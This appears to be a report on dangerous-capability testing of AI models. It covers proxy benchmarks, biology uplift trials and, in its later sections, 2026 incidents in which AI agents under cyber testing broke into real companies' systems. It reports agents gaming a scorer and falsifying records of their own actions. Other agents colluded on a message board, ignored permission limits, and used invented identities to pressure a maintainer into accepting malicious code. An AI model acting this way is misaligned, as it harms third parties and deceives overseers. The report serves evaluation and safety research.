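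Some subjects are too secret for a company to test alone. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who produces them, so staff without a security clearance cannot write realistic questions or grade the answers. Government specialists can instead run the tests in a classified setting and tell the company what to fix. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in such a setting in 2024. The public has to trust both the government and the company unless a cleared reviewer from outside the testing team can check the work.

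### Secrecy and outside checking

Secrecy about a test can keep dangerous material from people who would misuse it, but it can also hide a bad test's flaws from critics. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to review such tests. It argues that sharing more detail with a wider group of reviewers would help experts find ways to improve the tests.

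Outsiders can sometimes improve a test without its materials becoming public, as METR did with OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b. But confidential review works only if the reviewers see the important evidence and can say publicly what they did not see. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment, the stated reason was competition, not the danger of misuse. The Forum's tiers restrict some material because it is hazardous and some because it is proprietary. If a developer stated which reason applied to each omission, it would be easier to challenge secrecy that protects only its business.

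Much of the information a reader needs to judge a test is of little use to an attacker. A report can give the number of attempts, the computing budget, the experts' score and whether the model still refused questions, without revealing the prompts or answers. This is harder when a technique is so simple that naming it reveals how to do it, as with asking a model to reason step by step. For specific vulnerabilities, the Forum suggests wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. That works for a model on a company's own servers, but a fix does not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

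## Substitute tasks and trials with people

Test materials need less secrecy the further they are from the real hazard. Testers can ask a model about knowledge that a misuser would need first, or separately test the skills that make up a dangerous act. They can also put a person between the model and the world, or run an uplift trial on harmless material. All these designs leave a gap between what testers measure and the harm they fear, and their results so far conflict.

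### Questions about nearby knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), when most tests of hazardous knowledge were private and narrow. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which used the questions, this had kept many researchers from studying the problem. Li and colleagues could publish the questions because they cover background knowledge rather than the hazardous information itself. They also used the questions to test a method for making a model unlearn hazardous material without losing its other abilities. A low score on such questions is more informative than a high one, as with a basic virology exam.

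The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is closer to practical work. Its questions, written by experts, cover troubleshooting in the laboratory and sometimes include images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. The virologists who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They averaged about 22 per cent. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of them on questions from their own specialities.

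The table combines scores from Zhang and colleagues with later ones from Anthropic. The set-ups differed, so small differences mean little.

| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from mid-2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% |
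| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |

The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. If every question had five statements, and an expert independently judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time, the expert would get all five right on only 0.74⁵, or 22 per cent, of questions. By the same calculation, a score of 57 per cent requires about 89 per cent accuracy on each statement. The models do outperform the experts, but by less than the ratio of the two scores suggests.

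Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the experts' average. All the Claude models in the table score far above that, so the comparison can no longer help the company rule out danger. The imaginary company that set its threshold at the expert score would have the same problem.

Some developers now compare their models with one another's instead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model that scored 48.5 per cent on a related test of molecular biology, against an expert reference of 33 per cent. Yet Beam came eighth among 13 open models, and the company rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning it adds no material danger beyond comparable open-weight models. Under such a rule, a model's rating depends on what competitors have already released. Reflection AI also counted refusals on this test as wrong answers, so the scores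 may understate some models' capabilities.

### Separate skills instead of the whole act

To learn whether a model could spread copies of itself, testers have it try the steps separately instead of the whole process. RepliBench, which the British AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers four steps: getting money and computing power, copying a model's parameters, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

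A year earlier, Google DeepMind had split the same danger into tasks such as opening an email account and building a product that people would pay for. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) warned that tests like these were still well below the level that would justify radical action, so passing them could not by itself trigger a threshold.

Scores on the separate steps of a task do not combine easily into a score for the whole task. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten in about 35 per cent of attempts, if its errors are independent and it cannot retry. A real attacker could raise that rate by letting the model retry or by taking over the steps it does badly.

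*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, recommends linked tasks, each covering one step of the same imagined project. It also recommends automatic grading wherever possible, so that testers can run many models and vary the conditions.

Automatic grading can also make a model look safer than it is. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for notable ability. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the grading scheme rewards, so it did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability.

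### A person between the model and the world

Testers can let a model attempt more of a dangerous act if a person carries out its instructions or approves each one. ARC Evals did this in the 2023 test in which GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker. The model needed the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and a researcher operated TaskRabbit on its behalf. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The model could do only what the researcher allowed, but the researcher's help also made it harder to tell what the model could have done alone.

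Phuong described a way to measure such help. When a model cannot finish a task alone, it proposes several actions at each step and a person picks the best one. Choosing among eight options supplies 3 bits of information (log₂ 8), so ten such choices supply 30 bits. If a later model needs only 12 bits for the same task, testers can see that it is closer to working alone, even though both models would fail a pass-or-fail test. Google DeepMind hoped to use the trend to predict when a model would succeed unaided.

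In biology, the person can also supply practical skill. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 propose improvements to a harmless laboratory procedure and revise them over several rounds of real experiments. This shows how good a model's ideas are when competent people carry them out, which is more relevant to misuse by trained people than by novices.

### Uplift trials on paper

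In most uplift trials, both groups can search the internet, but only one can use AI. The difference between their results measures what AI adds to information already public.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first controlled trials, which asked people only to write plans. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published a trial in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using AI. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, which contributed to the company's decision to release that model under stronger protections. The groups had only eight to ten people each.

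Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. Their 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science, and each played an attacker planning to use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One group had the model from the start, and another had only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

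The team decided in advance to count help as material only if it was statistically significant and raised a grade by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the model helped least in biology. But experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in at least 19 per cent of cases in every field. So expert-level instructions did not guarantee a much better plan than people could write with a search engine.

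Another of the trial's rules is harder to defend. It compared the experts' estimates of whether a plan would work with how often real plots had led to an attack. About 55 per cent of known chemical plots had, but only 7 per cent of radiological ones. On average, the experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an 11 per cent chance of working and the radiological plans 23 per cent, so the radiological plans exceeded their threshold partly because so few past plots had led to an attack. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

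Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help found in the trial, updated its filters and repeated the test. The new version stayed below the thresholds. This is evidence that the safeguards work against people like these participants, but it does not show that the model has lost the underlying ability.

Anthropic tested more skilled people for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six with only the internet. But Anthropic had decided that only an average below 1.8 would be notable. Whoever sets a threshold has to specify whether it requires significant help or enough help to succeed,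 because a model can provide the first without the second, as it did here.

Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with 57 novices, who answered questions and did computer-based biology tasks. Their headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices with AI beat the experts, but the models often scored higher still on their own. For written tasks, a trial with novices can therefore make a model look weaker than a test of the model alone.

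The novices gained nothing from the AI on one task for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the AI's value on that task would have been in finding the paper. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals.

The choice of comparison group also affects what a trial measures. Reflection AI's trial, with 20 participants and no laboratory work, compared Beam with an existing open model. This comparison can show how much Beam helps beyond the AI people already have, but not how much AI helps altogether.

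### Uplift trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure, since a good plan is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An earlier version of the system, which could process images and speak, had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that did not have one.

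*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups worked four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks that model producing a virus without using a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

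The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

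Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a company's threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of success, its AI model would fall below the threshold on the central estimate, but the company could not rule out a doubling, because 2 lies inside the interval. A cautious company would use the upper end of the interval, just as a tester who has seen only failures uses the upper limit on the success rate.

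| Trial | People and model | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams; models from summer 2023 | Written attack plan | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students; GPT-4 | Written threat tasks | Internet only | At most mild help, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group; Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | No AI | 2.53 times the control group's result |
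| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices; o1 | Harmless laboratory procedure | Internet only | 3 of 5 finished first time, against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; several models from mid-2025 | Questions and computer tasks | Internet only | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; several models from mid-2025 | Harmless laboratory tasks | Internet only | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
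| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 biologists with Claude Mythos Preview, 6 without | Written protocol | Internet only | Significantly better, but 4.3 critical failures |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training; unreleased model | Written attack plans | Search engine | Material help in one field of four |

### Why question scores and laboratory results disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that novices answered more than three times as many questions correctly with AI, while Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI were no more likely to complete laboratory work. The two studies used many of the same models, so differences between the models cannot explain much of the difference in results.

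Novices may mainly lack tacit skill, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If tacit skill is the main obstacle, a threshold based on question scores will trigger safeguards too early when the danger comes from novices. It may still be about right for trained people, who already have the skill and lack only specialist knowledge.

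But the trial only partly fits this explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because it relies on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Far fewer completed a task that depended on choosing the right materials, for which the models often recommended the wrong ones. Part of the problem in that task was the models' poor advice, which a better model could correct without anyone improving their manual skills. A company that relied on tacit skill as a lasting barrier would need to check which steps had stopped people.

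Novices may also have used the models badly. Experts wrote the VCT questions, so the questions contain the details that matter. A novice in the laboratory has to notice and describe those details, and then recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting. If poor use of the models is the main reason for the poor result, the trial gives only a lower bound on how much they can help, and the danger could grow as people get better at using the same model. A developer would then need a wider safety margin, or participants who are good at getting help from AI. However, people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, which counts against this explanation.

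Some of the disagreement may come from tasks that were too easy or too hard. At Los Alamos, staff helped anyone who got stuck, and four of the five people without AI completed the first day's work, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish unaided. The tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial came close to that but proved too hard. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial in which 6.6 per cent succeed without AI needs about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

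When nearly everyone in a trial fails, or nearly everyone succeeds, a lack of difference between groups is not evidence that a model is safe, and a developer should not count it as a pass. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Testers can then see where AI helps without needing anyone to complete the whole procedure.

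A model may perform below its ability in a trial. In Anthropic's virology trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people using its predecessor averaged 5.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that this could reflect poor elicitation, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A simpler possible explanation is that the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the earlier group had four. If models do underperform in trials, a threshold that relies on trials alone will be too lenient.

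Even if question scores and laboratory results agreed, nobody could check whether harmless laboratory work predicts real harm. Hong and colleagues made their tasks easier than a real attempt by leaving out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but harder by not letting people ask anyone for help. Gupta and colleagues relied on experts' guesses about whether a plan would succeed, which they regard as unavoidable in such research.

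Developers can at least avoid treating one stage as if it were another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting the results separately for each kind of user. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory trials. Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.42, for example, are not directly comparable because they describe different tasks, and one is a ratio of odds while the other is a ratio of success rates. A state-backed team may gain little in relative terms because it is already skilled, but that small gain could matter more than a large one for a novice.

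### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, according to one of its researchers, whose reflections METR (2026) published. By December 2026, the models used in that trial were more than a year old. RAND's trial used models from the summer of 2023, so its results provide almost no evidence about how much current models could help an attacker.

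A finding that a model helped people stays relevant for longer than a finding that it did not. If an old model helped, a newer and more capable one probably would too, provided its safeguards are no stronger. But a newer model might help even if the old one did not. Some findings do not depend on the model. Hong and colleagues established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A new trial can use that figure to choose its tasks and size.

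METR's author proposes running such trials about every six months and using quicker question-based tests in between. That works only if scores on the quick tests change when trial results would. This may not hold for the VCT, on which Mythos 5 recently scored about the same as Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic's expert testers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. A developer relying only on the VCT would have seen no reason to repeat the trials.

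Researchers disagree somewhat about how practical frequent trials are. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how models respond to risky biology questions, calls uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and concludes that they cannot replace tests run on models alone. METR's author agrees on the last point, but sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But it occupied a team of four for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

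The six-monthly schedule also depends on a company being able to strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the trial's result before release.

### Small trials and a close decision

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a few people. The company had to judge whether the model had reached its higher weapons threshold, which concerns the ability to replace leading specialists. The company's most revealing test used a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with Mythos 5 and an expert in using language models.

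Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six pairs were equally good, the top two places would both go to pairs without a specialist a fifth of the time, so the result is consistent with that interpretation, but one or two unusually able pairs could also have produced it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs finished in 16 hours. No pair worked without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

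In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It released the model publicly as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology research.

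In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and objected that the decision depended mostly on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Because the filters were already in place, a mistake about the threshold would have done less damage than without them. METR's author recommends that the whole industry install filters before a trial shows they are needed, because building reliable ones can take months and a company that waits will not have them ready.

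## Incident reports from cyber tests that reached real systems

In the laboratory trials, people carried out whatever the models suggested, but in a hacking test the agent runs commands itself, so often only the limits of the test environment keep it away from real targets. Between January and July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real companies and people. Each organisation has published its own account.

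### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they would need. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The agents could install software packages from an internal service but had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from one another.

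OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got past both restrictions, partly by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work in teams, and did not plan to release it.

OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also broke into an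 application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

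Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the spread of private data. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not human readers.

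OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, while the people leading the response still did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

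Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led the company to begin shutting down the tests. It found evidence linking the tests to the break-in a day later, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first noticed similar behaviour.

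### Incidents in Irregular's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

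All six were capture-the-flag tests of hacking ability, run in an environment built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, but the tested models still had their safety training.

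In the most damaging incident, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on.

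Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

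The third incident involved an internal research model that could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

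The review had also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

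OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, tested in the same environment, had also exploited a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Irregular had told this model, too, that it had no internet access. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. It had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account of outside testing on 4 August.

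### The AI Security Institute's open-internet test

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, which let them download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker. AISI also disabled the developers' filters against hacking. Its prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

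Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

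The agent also sent real people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Scientific American reports that AISI considered these attempts its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

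The other two actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the set-up did not work. According to OpenAI, neither action was necessary to complete the exercise.

AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. This was much faster than in the other cases, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

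### Causes the incidents share

| Test | Route to the internet | Instructions | How the testers found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Breach of isolation | Exploit a specified flaw in a target program | Security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Mistake in the set-up | Find the flag; no internet access; no limits on where to look | Review of old transcripts | Up to about 3 months, and about 7 for the fourth incident |
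| AISI, cyber ranges | Deliberate choice | Attack the listed networks; no rules for using the internet | Security alert | 3 days |

The right fix depends on how the models reached the internet. OpenAI's isolation was too weak for the models it was testing. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check that the test environment was isolated. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider. But access alone does not explain the behaviour, since AISI's agents took no unsanctioned action in the other 112 runs.

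All three organisations had removed the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how these models behave when ordinary customers use them.

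Unclear instructions contributed in different ways. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, so any system it could reach looked like part of the exercise. AISI gave its agents a list of permitted networks, but they still went beyond it. AISI saw no need to forbid attacks on real people because it expected safety training to prevent them. It did have reason to expect cheating. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

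The agents also tended to misbehave when they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, though neither OpenAI nor the test's creators had meant to include such tasks.

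Two of Anthropic's first three incidents also began when Claude could not reach its simulated target. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. AISI doubts this is the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed.

The conditions that give the most accurate measurement of hacking ability also give an agent the most time and motive to look for a way around the task. AISI's own research had shown that tests with small computing budgets badly understate this ability, so testers have good reason to set hard tasks and let agents work on them for a long time. But OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, and Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

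Nobody monitored the tests closely enough to intervene early. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. Anthropic and Irregular could have caught the open connection by checking for it beforehand or following the logs during the tests. All three organisations have since tightened isolation and monitoring.

### How often it happens

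Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, a tester who made 1,000 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing no incident. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without an incident exclude only rates above about one in 333, which is about 70 times Anthropic's figure. The tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one incident.

Anthropic's rate depends heavily on which runs are included. Its denominator is the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the rate must be higher among those in which it had an open connection and could not reach its intended target. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. AISI's rate, 10 runs in 122, is about one in 12, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's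 original rate. AISI's agents all had internet access and a difficult task, so the gap reflects the set-ups at least as much as the models. None of these figures measures how often a given model misbehaves.

Runs of the same exercise share its faults, but estimates of this kind also treat each run as a separate chance for something to go wrong. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company because one exercise happened to use that company's name. Counting incidents instead of affected runs gives three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000.

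Linked runs also make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a tester repeats 20 exercises 50 times each and all 1,000 runs are clean, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same exercise. The correction Kaur applies to similar prompts divides the number of runs by 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5. The 1,000 runs then count as about 39 independent ones, and the highest incident rate consistent with them rises from 0.3 to nearly 8 per cent.

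The problem is worse when agents can influence one another. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board around the time of the attack soon joined in. A few agents' discoveries drew in most of the others, so their decisions to join were not independent. Many clean runs before those discoveries would have been a poor guide to later runs.

AISI's comparison between models has the same weakness. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this behaviour, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least 9 of the 10 cases would be less than 2 per cent. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong because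 an earlier one did. GPT-5.6 Sol's single case also involved a token that another company's agent had left behind.

All these counts exclude incidents that nobody noticed. The victims in Anthropic's incidents had not alerted the company, and its own first search missed an incident. A developer may have no recorded incidents only because it has never searched its old transcripts.

### A faulty test or a faulty model?

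In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. It had told the models they had no internet access and asked them to break into something, and they did. Some of AISI's critics took a similar view of its test, arguing that evaluators should not be surprised when a model hacks real systems to reach a goal that could well involve hacking them, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026).

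The organisations had to admit to failures that included weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI and months of undetected intrusions at Anthropic. Those admissions are hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that this was a publicity stunt to show off powerful models.

Anthropic later withdrew much of its July interpretation because it had inferred Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning, which it came to regard as a mistake. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise signs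 of a real system.

A simple false belief therefore does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly pursued their task despite the risk of harm. It was also less reassured by the research model that had stopped by itself, because that model continued the attack on most reruns.

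Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident, but they look like a less dependable remedy for Mythos 5.

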